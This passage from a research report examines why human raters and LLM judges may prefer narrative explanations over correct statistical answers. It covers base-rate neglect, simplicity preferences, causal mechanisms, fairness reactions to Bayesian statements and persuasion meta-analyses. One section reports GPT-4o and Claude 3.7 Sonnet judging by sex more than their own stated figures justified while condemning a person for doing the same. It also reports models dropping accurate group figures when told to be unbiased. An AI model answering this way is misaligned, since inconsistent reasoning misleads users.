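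In the taxicab problem, people may assume that a witness who knows the city already allows for most cabs being Green, in which case 80% could be a sensible answer. The researchers therefore replaced the witness's errors with faded paint, which made 20% of each company's cabs look like the other's. Of the 24 MIT students who read this version, 11 gave the exact answer of 41%, compared with 2 of the 23 who read about an error-prone witness.

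On this account, it is sometimes right to ignore a base rate. Suppose 70% of a poetry class are 5 feet 7 inches or shorter because most of the class are women. A man in the class is no more likely to be short than other men are. But if 70% of a horse-racing team are that short because the team recruits short people, a man on the team is more likely to be short than other men are. Students' estimates largely followed this distinction. So an answer that quotes a frequency can be wrong because the frequency isn't relevant to the case, and a rater who rejects it may be reasoning well.

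These experiments were small and relied heavily on MIT students. Even when the problem mentioned cysts or faded paint, more than half of the participants answered incorrectly. A causal link also usually makes a fact better evidence, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the causal link or to the fact's relevance.

### How much of this is really error?

*Improving Bayesian Reasoning* recounts how the earliest research, by Ward Edwards and others, showed that people changed their minds too little in response to new evidence. This is almost the opposite of ignoring base rates, which Kahneman and Tversky later showed people often do. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that psychologists had been "oversold" on the fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when the base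 rates are reliable, learned from experience or easy to picture as frequencies. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, and it is not obvious how much weight they deserve.

*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply published alongside the review, calls it persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. Koehler (1997) accepts in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* that much depends on the starting assumption. The five-point difference between the groups who judged the engineers and lawyers was statistically significant, so people did not ignore the base rate entirely, but they used it far less than Bayes' rule requires. For a preference label, this underuse matters more than whether people use the base rate at all. A rater who lowers her estimate from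 90% to 80% because the disease is rare has used the base rate, but she will still think the correct answer of 9% is wrong.

Gigerenzer (1991) objects more radically that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. On one long-established view, probability describes how often something happens in a group and has no meaning for a single person such as Linda. He recommends asking about natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone might meet them in life, such as "9 of the 98 who test positive". He and a colleague later found that people reached the exact answer to Bayesian problems about half the time when the figures came in this form. Counts also reduce errors about conjunctions. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher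 figure for the second question. Only 25% did so when the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also asked how many were over 55.

Psychologists disagree about why people use base rates better when a problem gives counts instead of percentages. Gigerenzer and his supporters argue that human minds evolved to handle counts. Others point out that counts make the problem easier, because they show which group belongs to which and leave less arithmetic to do. Both explanations suggest that counts would also help a rater decide whether to believe an answer.

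People who rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller" in the Linda problem may not be making an error, because they may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also tested 103 physicians, who judged an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one to be more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Of the 62 physicians who said how they had understood the question, 60 had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only symptom.

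Taking "probable" to mean something like plausible cannot explain a result that Tversky and Kahneman got without using the word. They offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of the die, and 65% of those playing for real money chose it. However, in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found significantly fewer errors about Linda when they paid people modestly for correct answers, and fewer still when people could consult one another.

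Tversky and Kahneman themselves raise the objection that a less probable answer can be more useful, which is a serious problem for studies of raters. If a friend asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" is a more useful guess than "she's a bank teller", and may be worth the greater risk of being wrong. They don't think this explains their results, since the error also appears in bets and numerical estimates. But raters are often judging whether an answer is helpful, and by that standard a preference for the more informative answer can be reasonable. One student, after conceding that the rule was valid, told the researchers, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Developers are also asking for an opinion when they ask raters only which answer is better.

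### What this predicts for raters

Raters are likely to neglect base rates most when an answer gives the base rate as a bare percentage and the question contains vivid personal details. The tired patient's question is an example, because her symptoms fit the common idea of an ill person. People ignored the base rate in Dick's case even though the details about him were uninformative, so the patient's symptoms could mislead a rater even if they have no diagnostic value.

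She should do better with the story that uses counts, since counts helped people in these experiments. An answer could also give the false positives a cause. For example, it could explain that most positive results in a screening programme come from harmless cysts, if that is true of the test. That explanation would be both narrative and correct, and would appeal to a rater who likes causes. The evidence that counts help is stronger than the evidence that causes do, because Sloman failed to replicate the taxicab effect. Judging someone else's explanation may also differ from solving the problem oneself.

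## What makes people rate an explanation as good?

Raters judge answers they didn't have to work out themselves, and they may like an answer for reasons that have little to do with how probable it is. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement by showing people explanations and asking which one is most satisfying, or how good each one is. A wrong explanation can easily have many of the features people like, such as a single cause behind everything or a lot of concrete detail.

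### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels" (an invented body part). One disease always causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one symptom each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. This choice is sensible if all three diseases are equally common, because an alien is then more likely to catch the first disease than both of the others.

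Lombrozo then gave the frequencies to another 144 students, split into eight groups of 18 that each saw a different set. One group read that the disease with both symptoms affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and the other two affected 610 and 620. If aliens catch the diseases independently, about 504 of them should have both common ones, so the two-disease explanation is ten times as probable. The table shows five of the groups.

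| Probability of the two diseases, relative to the single one | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|
| One-fifteenth | 94% |
| 1.1 times | 89% |
| 1.5 times | 61% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 39% |

The students responded to the frequencies, but Lombrozo estimates that they behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair (95% interval 2.3 to 6). Her fitted curve implies that students would split evenly when the two diseases were about five times as probable. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, report that people switched to the two-disease explanation only when it was ten times as probable, but most students had already switched by then. Having one cause instead of two added about 1.3 points to an explanation's Bradley–Terry score.

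The screening example has a similar structure. Illness is a single cause that seems to account for both the patient's tiredness and her positive test. If she is healthy, the two are unrelated, because a hard year has tired her out and the test has given a false positive. She is about ten times as likely to be healthy as ill, which matches the last row of the table, where 39% of students (7 of 18) still preferred the single cause. The sample was small and the students were judging an alien, so the figure doesn't predict how often raters would do the same. It does show that some people prefer a simple explanation even when they have the figures that count against it.

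Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain this. On a separate problem that needed the same kind of calculation, 69% of the students got the right answer, but these students were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. About half of all the students justified their choice by saying it was more probable, whichever explanation they had chosen. Simplicity apparently influenced what they thought was probable.

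The preference for simpler explanations also influenced what people remembered. In another experiment, 108 students watched test results for many aliens, chose an explanation and then estimated how common each disease was. The disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the single-disease one, students who chose it estimated 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. A rater who has accepted a story might similarly misremember a base rate that contradicts it.

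Lombrozo's last experiment tested two ways of weakening the preference for the single-disease explanation. It used the frequencies that made the two diseases 1.5 times as probable as the single one. One group also read how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including the 73 who had both diseases in the two-disease explanation. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. Another group didn't get these counts but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, and 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%. The experiment had just 48 participants, but it suggests that working out the relevant number for people helps more than telling them to think about probability. The counted story in the screening example provides such a number, since it includes the fact that nine of the 98 people who test positive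 are ill.

A much larger set of experiments also suggests that people's liking for simple explanations depends on what they know. Sehl, Friedman and Denison, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, ran seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 participants, according to the abstract of their paper *Doing things efficiently*, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Participants compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it had happened or as methods for making it happen. Without statistics, they preferred the simple option in both cases. When they learned how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often shrank and reversed. The psychologists conclude that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like efficient methods, which is that fewer causes produce the same outcome.

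*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) found that evidence for a more complex explanation weakened people's preference for the simpler one but did not eliminate it. People also judged simplicity by counting only the causes that were themselves unexplained. A long chain of events can therefore seem simple if it starts from a single cause, such as the year of pressure in the strain story. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes had to explain two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. With a different causal structure, people preferred the complex explanation.

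### A mechanism or a correlation

The number of causes in an answer is only loosely related to whether it tells a story. Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) address this report's question more directly in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, because they varied a causal story and a statistic separately. They ran five experiments with more than 1,700 participants.

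In one example, participants read about a survey of 160 people in a coastal town. A table showed how many of them were raising twins and how many had noticed an approaching tsunami early. The two facts were either unrelated or closely correlated. Some participants also read about a mechanism that might link them: parents of twins see two very similar things side by side every day, get better at noticing small differences, and so notice the subtle changes that come before a tsunami.

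Some participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how good "because AJ is raising twins" was as an explanation of why a resident called AJ noticed the tsunami early. Others rated how strong the causal relationship was. The table shows how much the correlation and the mechanism raised each rating in two of the experiments. The second experiment used less extreme correlations and worded the two questions more similarly.

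| What participants learned | Rise in rating of the explanation | Rise in rating of causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation, first wording | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Mechanism, first wording | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Strong correlation, matched wording | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Mechanism, matched wording | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The mechanism raised ratings of the explanation more than ratings of the causal claim, while the correlation had a larger effect on ratings of the causal claim. In the earliest experiment, however, the mechanism's effects on the two ratings did not differ significantly, possibly because a long practice session with tables had drawn participants' attention to the numbers. With the matched wording, the difference in the correlation's effects was also not significant.

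This is close to a choice between a narrative explanation and a statistical answer, because the mechanism is a short causal story and the correlation is a fact about frequencies in a group. The mechanism made the explanation seem better even though participants learned only that the researchers behind the survey had thought of it, and nobody had shown that it was real. In another experiment, with 91 people, the mechanism was part of the explanation itself, as it would be in a chatbot's answer. Spelling out the steps raised the rating by 2.1 points, while a vague reference to a multi-step pathway raised it by only 0.5.

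However, the statistics mattered more. With the first wording, a strong correlation raised ratings of the explanation about three times as much as a mechanism did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the correlation was perfect and the mechanism was far-fetched. Even so, people who like mechanisms don't ignore data they can see. The risk for preference labels is probably greatest when the rater doesn't have the relevant figures, or when the figures are inconclusive.

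### Which statistics people use

In *Explanatory Judgment, Probability, and Abductive Inference*, Colombo, Postma-Nilsenová and Sprenger (2016) tested whether people use both correlations, which compare two groups, and base rates, which describe only one, when they evaluate a hypothesis. In one of their problems, urn A contains 67% white balls and 33% black, and urn B contains only white. Someone picks an urn and draws a ball from it. The researchers told 671 students how likely each urn was to be picked and what colour the ball was, or gave them an everyday problem with the same structure. The students then rated a hypothesis, such as that the ball came from urn B.

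How strongly the ball's colour supported the hypothesis had a large effect on the ratings, but the base rate (25%, 50% or 75%) had no detectable effect. The base rate is irrelevant after a black ball, which can only have come from urn A, but it should have a large effect after a white ball. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of the hypothesis that a white ball came from urn B, combined with the equivalent ratings from the everyday problems.

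| Base rate of the hypothesis | Correct probability by Bayes' rule | Rating as an explanation | Rating as probable, confirmed and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 82% | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The flat ratings in the third column are defensible, because urn B would explain a white ball equally well however likely the urn was to be picked. The ratings in the last column are harder to defend, because a hypothesis with an 82% probability should seem more acceptable than one with a 33% probability. These students neglected the base rate when evaluating a hypothesis that someone else had supplied, a task closer to a rater's than estimating whether Jack is an engineer.

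Each student saw only one base rate, which may have made it easier to overlook. Lombrozo describes an earlier experiment by Lagnado in which 20 computer science graduate students saw the same medical problem with several sets of probabilities. None preferred a simple explanation when it was less probable. Raters, however, usually see a question once, with one set of facts.

People's own beliefs about what is plausible influence their ratings much more than a stated base rate does. Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017), in *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, wrote short reports of fictitious studies. Some reports supported credible claims, such as a link between anabolic steroids and physical strength, and others supported incredible ones, such as a link between eating pizza and immunity to flu. The groups in each report differed either slightly (22% against 20%) or greatly (42%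 against 6%). When the results appeared as numbers, the large difference raised ratings of the credible claims but had no clear effect on the incredible ones. When they appeared as pie charts, the large difference raised ratings of both.

This could lower ratings of the correct answer to the patient's question. A rater who thinks a positive test means illness will find "about 9%" hard to believe, and the figures that support it may do little to persuade her. A picture of the 98 people who test positive might be more persuasive.

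Causal wording can also make up for a lack of credibility. In another of the 2017 experiments, people rated the incredible claims higher when the report used "causes" instead of "is associated with", but the wording made no difference to the credible ones. The phrase "leads to" had no reliable effect on the ratings of either kind.

In an earlier experiment, however, 237 people who read similar reports found a difference of 48% against 13% no more convincing than one of 25% against 22% (Colombo, Bucher and colleagues, 2015, *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*). They gave higher ratings to both credible and incredible claims when the reports used the word "causes". Half of those reports used causal language, whereas the 2017 reports that varied the statistics all used the neutral phrase "co-occurs with". Causal language may have distracted people from the numbers, although neither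 study tested this.

### Detail and completeness

People also seem to like detail for its own sake. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, asked 61 people to rate three explanations of a landslide and another 61 to rate three of a poor strawberry harvest. The abstract explanation of the landslide called the slope "steep", and the concrete one gave the angle as 37 degrees. A third version added true but irrelevant facts, such as that the hill was five miles north of a lilac festival.

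Both groups rated the concrete explanation higher than the abstract one, by about half a standard deviation. They rated the version with irrelevant facts about as highly as the concrete one, although they said those facts had little to do with the cause. The patient's bad sleep could therefore make the strain story more appealing, or at least not less, even if the rater realises that it doesn't help identify the cause.

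The preference for concrete explanations may not be a preference for stories over numbers, because many of the concrete details were numbers, including the angle of the slope and the share of the hill covered by plants. But numbers alone don't explain the preference, because when Bechlivanidis and colleagues added numerical ranges to the abstract explanations in a follow-up, ratings did not improve. People also gave lower ratings to concrete explanations that didn't convey the important causal properties. People may prefer concrete explanations because precise details make the writer seem expert or truthful, and raters might judge a chatbot the same way.

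When explaining real-world events, people sometimes prefer more causes to fewer. Lim and Oppenheimer describe an experiment in which participants judged explanations for why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and people in the countryside. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an explanation that combined the two. All of these causes could have contributed, and an explanation that mentions only some of them is incomplete, so this preference need not be the conjunction fallacy.

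To reconcile this with the alien experiments, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In the first of their four studies, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year, described with either one achievement or three. They expected a satisfying explanation of the longer version to be more complex, rating it 5.6 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the shorter one. The same pattern appeared when people wrote their own explanations and when they evaluated ones the researchers supplied.

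The patient's message mentions tiredness, bad sleep, a hard year and a positive test. A rater might believe "about 9%" and still find it an incomplete reply to all of that. This would lower the rating of the bare figure, but not of a correct answer that dealt with each of the patient's worries.

### Is it a mistake to value a mechanism?

Vasil and Lombrozo use a historical example to show why knowing a mechanism is useful. In nineteenth-century Vienna, about 10% of women who gave birth in one hospital clinic died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4% in another. A woman could choose the safer clinic from those figures alone. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis then discovered that doctors in the first clinic were carrying matter from autopsies to the delivery room on their hands. This let him predict that handwashing would save lives and that moving the same doctors to a different building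 would not.

Vasil and Lombrozo tested whether people use mechanisms in this way. After the ratings, participants judged whether someone new was likely to notice a tsunami early. Both a strong correlation and a mechanism made them more confident when the new person was also raising twins, but only the mechanism did when the person was an expert at spotting forged paintings, who would also be used to looking for small differences. So people can apply a mechanism to situations that the original statistics don't cover, which is a good reason to value mechanisms. But the mechanism has to be true, and the one these participants used was only the researchers' guess.

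Colombo, Postma-Nilsenová and Sprenger discuss a more general objection by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If a good explanation makes someone believe a hypothesis more strongly than its probability warrants, their beliefs violate Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, it is unclear what the quality of the explanation adds. One reply is that the qualities of an explanation help people estimate probabilities they don't know. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether simplicity might be a cue to a hypothesis's probability when the figures are uncertain. This would explain Lombrozo's result that most people gave up the simple explanation once they knew how many aliens had both diseases. On this view, it is reasonable to rely on a satisfying explanation when there are no figures, but a mistake to disregard good figures in favor of one.

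A mechanism can also be evidence, depending on how easily people can come up with one. Suppose they can think of a plausible mechanism for half of all true causal relationships, but for only a tenth of coincidences (figures invented for illustration). Finding a mechanism would then multiply the odds that a relationship is causal by five. If people could think of one for any two facts, finding one would leave the odds unchanged, just as the patient's tiredness did. Vasil and Lombrozo wrote one for twins and tsunamis, and a chatbot can do the same for almost any pair of facts. A fluent mechanism in a chatbot's answer may therefore be weak evidence, even though a rater has good reason to trust mechanisms that careful researchers have tested.

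The user's question also matters. Most of these experiments asked people to explain something that had already happened, which often calls for a mechanism. But the patient wants to know whether she is ill. Even an accurate account of how the disease causes tiredness would tell her almost nothing about that, because healthy people are tired just as often. A rater who finds the account convincing may not notice that it hasn't answered her question.

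## Do people mark down a correct statistical answer as unfair?

Raters can also mark down a correct statistical answer when they have no narrative explanation to compare it with. They may think the answer is unfair if it treats people differently because of their sex, race or religion. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, tested this with a statement about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Their participants, like raters, judged someone else's answer.

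### Why the two probabilities differ

Suppose a man and a woman work at the same American hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, but we don't know which is which. About two-thirds of American doctors are men and most nurses are women, so assume the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor and the woman 30%. We then learn that one of them has performed surgery. This is strong evidence that the person is the doctor, but not proof, since nurses carry out some minor operations, such as removing skin cancers. The evidence multiplies the starting odds, as the positive test did in the screening example.

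If surgery is ten times as common among doctors as among nurses, the odds of being a doctor are 10 × 70/30 for the man, a probability of 96%, and 10 × 30/70 for the woman, a probability of 81%. The table shows how this gap depends on the strength of the evidence.

| How many times as common surgery is among doctors | Man is the doctor, if he operated | Woman is the doctor, if she operated | Gap in percentage points |
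|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 46% | 36 |
| 10 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 99.77% | 0.2 |

The man's odds of being a doctor are 5.44 times the woman's in every row, the same factor as in the problem about engineers and lawyers. But the gap in percentage points shrinks almost to zero as the evidence becomes decisive. The answer "They are equally likely to be doctors" is therefore badly wrong in the first row, nearly right in the last, and exactly right for anyone who believes that nurses never operate.

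### How people judged the statistician

In the first study, 199 people read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. When asked which was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said the two were equally likely and 7% chose the man. Participants then read that "person X" had said the man was more likely, and rated the statement from 1 to 7. The average was 2.1 for fairness, 2.3 for justness, 2.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for intelligence, all well below the midpoint of 4.

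People were much more tolerant when the statement concerned other jobs. Another 604 participants read about a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. A person X thought the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. At least a third of participants agreed with X in each case, and the average ratings were between 3.5 and 3.8. Base rates can't fully explain the difference, because the proportion of men is similar among butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may care more about equality in high-status professions.

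The third study made the statistics more prominent. It told 402 people that one of the pair was a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked them to compare two percentages. Person X said either that the man's percentage was higher, which got an average rating of 2.5, or that the two were the same, which got 6.3. Participants also received 30 cents each and could give some of it to X. When X favoured the man, they gave an average of 4 cents, and 65% gave nothing. When X said the chances were equal, they gave an average of 10 cents, and 31% gave nothing. In a further experiment, people paid their own money to punish X for the statistical answer.

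If we pair each participant who met one version of X with each who met the other, the egalitarian X got more money in 71% of pairs, counting ties as half. That corresponds to a lead of about 0.9 points in a Bradley–Terry model. Nobody saw the two answers side by side, so raters comparing them directly could favour the egalitarian answer more or less strongly.

These participants may have thought that X was wrong. To find out, Cao and colleagues asked a new group for their own probabilities. Before learning who had operated, they gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor and the woman a 30% chance. Those who learned that the man had operated raised his chance to 86%, and those who learned that the woman had operated raised hers to 78%. By Bayes' rule, their own estimates of how often doctors and nurses operate implied 88% and 72%. They therefore used the base rate, although the gap between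 the man and the woman was only about half as large as it should have been. About a third said that nurses never perform surgery, so for them "equally likely" was the correct answer.

The fifth study gave both tasks to the same 348 people. They first estimated the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot rather than a flight attendant. Their average estimate was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. After some trivia questions, they judged the original statement about surgery. 79% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and X's average rating was 3.3. Even among people who gave X the lowest possible rating on every scale, the fitted estimates of the chance of being the pilot were 92% for a man and 81% for a woman.

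Each person in that study estimated the chance for either the man or the woman, so the 22-point gap is a difference between groups. However, everyone also said beforehand who was more likely to be the pilot. Cao and colleagues calculate that 71% of participants relied on sex in their own estimates but not when choosing a statement about the surgeons. The result also held when the researchers swapped the occupations. So the condemnation can't all come from a belief that surgery proves someone is a doctor. X's ratings were higher here than in the first study, possibly because participants had just been thinking about base rates.

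### Two older models gave similar verdicts

If LLM judges share this reaction, replacing human raters with models would not remove it from the labels. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the studies on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the median of X's combined rating on the four scales, and the human figures come from the original data.

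| Occupation in X's statement | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Butcher | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Firefighter | 3.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Construction worker | 4 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Doctor, after the respondent's own estimate about pilots | 3.25 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, which repeats the fifth study, both models rated the statistical reasoner lower than people did. In the first row, GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly from people's. Claude gave harsher ratings than GPT-4o in most conditions, and in the money game it always gave the statistical X nothing and the egalitarian X 15 cents. GPT-4o gave both about 15 cents. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, the models' ratings also depended on whether the man or the woman came first, while people's did not.

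Vitali and Banaji call the result hypocrisy, but the models' answers about surgery don't support that charge. Claude always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o said so 99% of the time. If no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have performed surgery are both certain to be doctors, so X is wrong to distinguish between them.

The answers about pilots are harder to defend. GPT-4o put the chance that a person who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot at 98% for a man and 92% for a woman. Claude's averages were 99% and 95%. Yet both models had nearly always answered that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, which implies a 100% chance for both the man and the woman. The person's sex therefore affected the models' answers more than their own figures justified, and the models then condemned X for taking sex into account.

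Both models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on current ones. Newer models can identify many group differences. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for about 80% of 382 differences between groups in opinion surveys. We can't infer from this how they would rate an answer that mentions such a difference.

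Telling a model to avoid bias can also make it abandon a correct statistical answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote new questions, and for half of them the correct answer distinguished between groups, for example by naming the group that was overrepresented in an occupation. When they told three large models to be unbiased, the models usually did worse on that half. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in a job could switch to answering that neither sex was.

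These were also older models, from 2024, but the finding suggests that a general warning against stereotypes in developers' written instructions could lead raters and LLM judges to reject accurate figures. When Wang and colleagues instead encouraged models to identify differences between groups, the models also reported differences where there were none. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore scores the two abilities separately, using 1,121 of these questions where the groups differ and 698 where they should get equal treatment.

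### Could the raters be right?

People who condemn X may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about X. Cao and colleagues point out that a sexist or a feminist statistician could make the same statement, and that listeners may think a sexist is the more likely source. Suppose that one person in ten is prejudiced against women in medicine, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to volunteer this remark (both figures are invented). A listener who applies Bayes' rule, as X did with a different base rate, would then raise the probability that the speaker is prejudiced from 10% to about 53%.

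Vitali and Banaji reply that their respondents had just made a similar judgement themselves. But people can make an estimate when a researcher asks for one and still distrust someone who announces one. A better reply is that prejudice doesn't make a statement false, yet people rated X's accuracy almost as low as X's fairness. Their dislike of X may have affected every rating, and Hosking and colleagues suspected the same of their own raters.

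Saying "The man is more likely to be a doctor" about two people who have both performed surgery also implies that the gap is worth mentioning, and perhaps that surgery performed by a woman counts for less. When the evidence is nearly decisive, "equally likely" may leave a listener with a more accurate picture. However, the exaggeration can't be the only problem, because people also condemned a version of X who said that the man was exactly 8 percentage points more likely.

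Some philosophers go further and argue that fairness affects what a person ought to believe. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* discusses Mary, whom someone expects to be an administrative assistant rather than a faculty member because she is a woman. Even if statistics support that expectation, it may lead the person to talk down to her, and it reinforces the association between women and low-status work. On some views, the belief itself wrongs her. The paper describes this as a conflict in which nobody can satisfy both rationality and morality. Other philosophers try to include moral considerations in the reasoning. *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) develops a Bayesian framework for people who are unsure how much weight such considerations deserve.

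In the hospital example, the woman is at a disadvantage. The evidence that she is the doctor has to be 5.44 times as strong as the evidence about the man for an observer to be equally confident in each. Research on hiring and promotion has found that women often have to give more proof of their competence than men.

But treating the man and the woman as equally likely to be the doctor also leads to errors. Across 100 hospital pairs like this one, before learning who operated, an observer who gives every woman a 50% chance of being the doctor should expect 50 female doctors, although the base rate implies 30. That error may be acceptable when deciding whom to address as "doctor", but it would be serious in a forecast of how many women will need a doctor's uniform. A developer therefore has to decide whether a question calls for a probability or for advice on how to treat someone. Huang, Yan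 and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *FACT-OR-FAIR*. They expect models to give accurate figures about groups, but count it as a fault to apply those figures too readily to individuals, and they prove that a model cannot fully satisfy both aims.

Raters may know that a statistical answer is correct and still mark it down as unfair. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people feel justified in holding morally desirable beliefs even when they think they lack enough evidence for them. Better statistical training might not change these raters' choices, because they may already understand what the figures imply.

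### Which questions this affects

This reaction should matter mainly for questions that sort people by sex, race, religion or a similar category and then ask about an individual, such as which of two job applicants is more likely to be an engineer. The results for butchers and construction workers suggest that even on these questions its strength depends on the group and the occupation. Raters may reject a correct statistical answer in favour of "equally likely", which is no more narrative than the answer they rejected. If a test of narrative explanations included such questions, a researcher could misread raters' concern about fairness as a preference for narrative explanations.

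Perceived unfairness should have little effect on most of the problems discussed so far. The 1% base rate in the screening example covers everyone who takes the test, and an estimate of how many cabs are Blue or how many new businesses fail is unfair to nobody. Unfairness therefore shouldn't explain why a rater prefers the strain story to "about 9%".

Medical questions can fall in between, because many diseases are more common in one sex or ethnic group. A chatbot that lowers a patient's estimated risk because she is a woman uses the same kind of reasoning as person X, but raters may accept it more readily when the purpose is to help her. Cao and colleagues did not test a case like that.

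## Do stories persuade more than numbers, and do they help people spot errors?

A rater choosing between a correct figure and a wrong story is likely to pick the one that convinces her, unless she likes the other better. Communication researchers have compared stories with statistics for decades. In a typical experiment, two groups read different versions of a message with the same aim, such as persuading people to get vaccinated against a virus. One version describes a woman who caught the virus and fell ill, and the other gives the number of people who will catch it. The researchers then measure what readers believe, how they feel about the vaccine or whether they intend to get it.

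### Small average differences

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of persuasion experiments. To compare statistics with stories, they used a collection of 16 comparisons, with 1,836 participants, that Allen and Preiss published in 1997. Statistics were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.044, but the 95% interval (−0.051 to 0.139) includes no difference.

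The table converts this and three other correlations into the chance that a random reader of one version is more convinced than a random reader of the other. A chance of 50% would mean no difference. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the range in which the true result of a similar new study would probably fall.

| Comparison | Correlation | Chance that the version named first convinces more | Range for a new study |
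|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics against a story | 0.044 | 52% | 32% to 72% |
| A story against a message without one | 0.067 | 54% | 44% to 63% |
| Strong arguments against weak ones | 0.190 | 61% | 45% to 75% |
| More evidence against less | 0.225 | 63% | 52% to 73% |

The average advantage of statistics is only about 0.1 points in Bradley–Terry terms. The wide range of results matters more, because one researcher could find that statistics clearly persuade better and another that stories do, without either making a mistake. Of the 30 choices, giving more evidence was one of only two that O'Keefe and Hoeken would expect to help almost every time.

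The top two rows do not contradict each other, because a message without a story can be a plain argument with no statistics. What stories are compared with also matters for the larger effect in Braddock and Dillard's (2016) *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, which found correlations of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes, equivalent to about 60% in the table. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that those studies compared people who received a story with people who received no such message. They show that telling a story works better than saying nothing, but raters do not face that choice.

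### When statistics win

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on their intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, whereas both stories and intentions involve more feeling. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found a partly similar split in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*. Stories made people see a greater risk and intend to do more about it. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when the figures were local.

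Choosing the better of two answers seems more like forming a belief or attitude than planning an action, so this evidence suggests that raters will slightly favour statistics.

Emotional stakes also affect whether stories or statistics persuade more. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. They found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, the subject was health, or the issue affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive in the opposite cases. The tired patient is asking about a serious disease she might have herself, so all three conditions favour a story. A paid rater reads the same question as somebody else's problem, which favours statistics. If the pattern carries over to AI answers, developers who train on ordinary users' votes would collect labels that favour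 stories more than hired raters' labels do.

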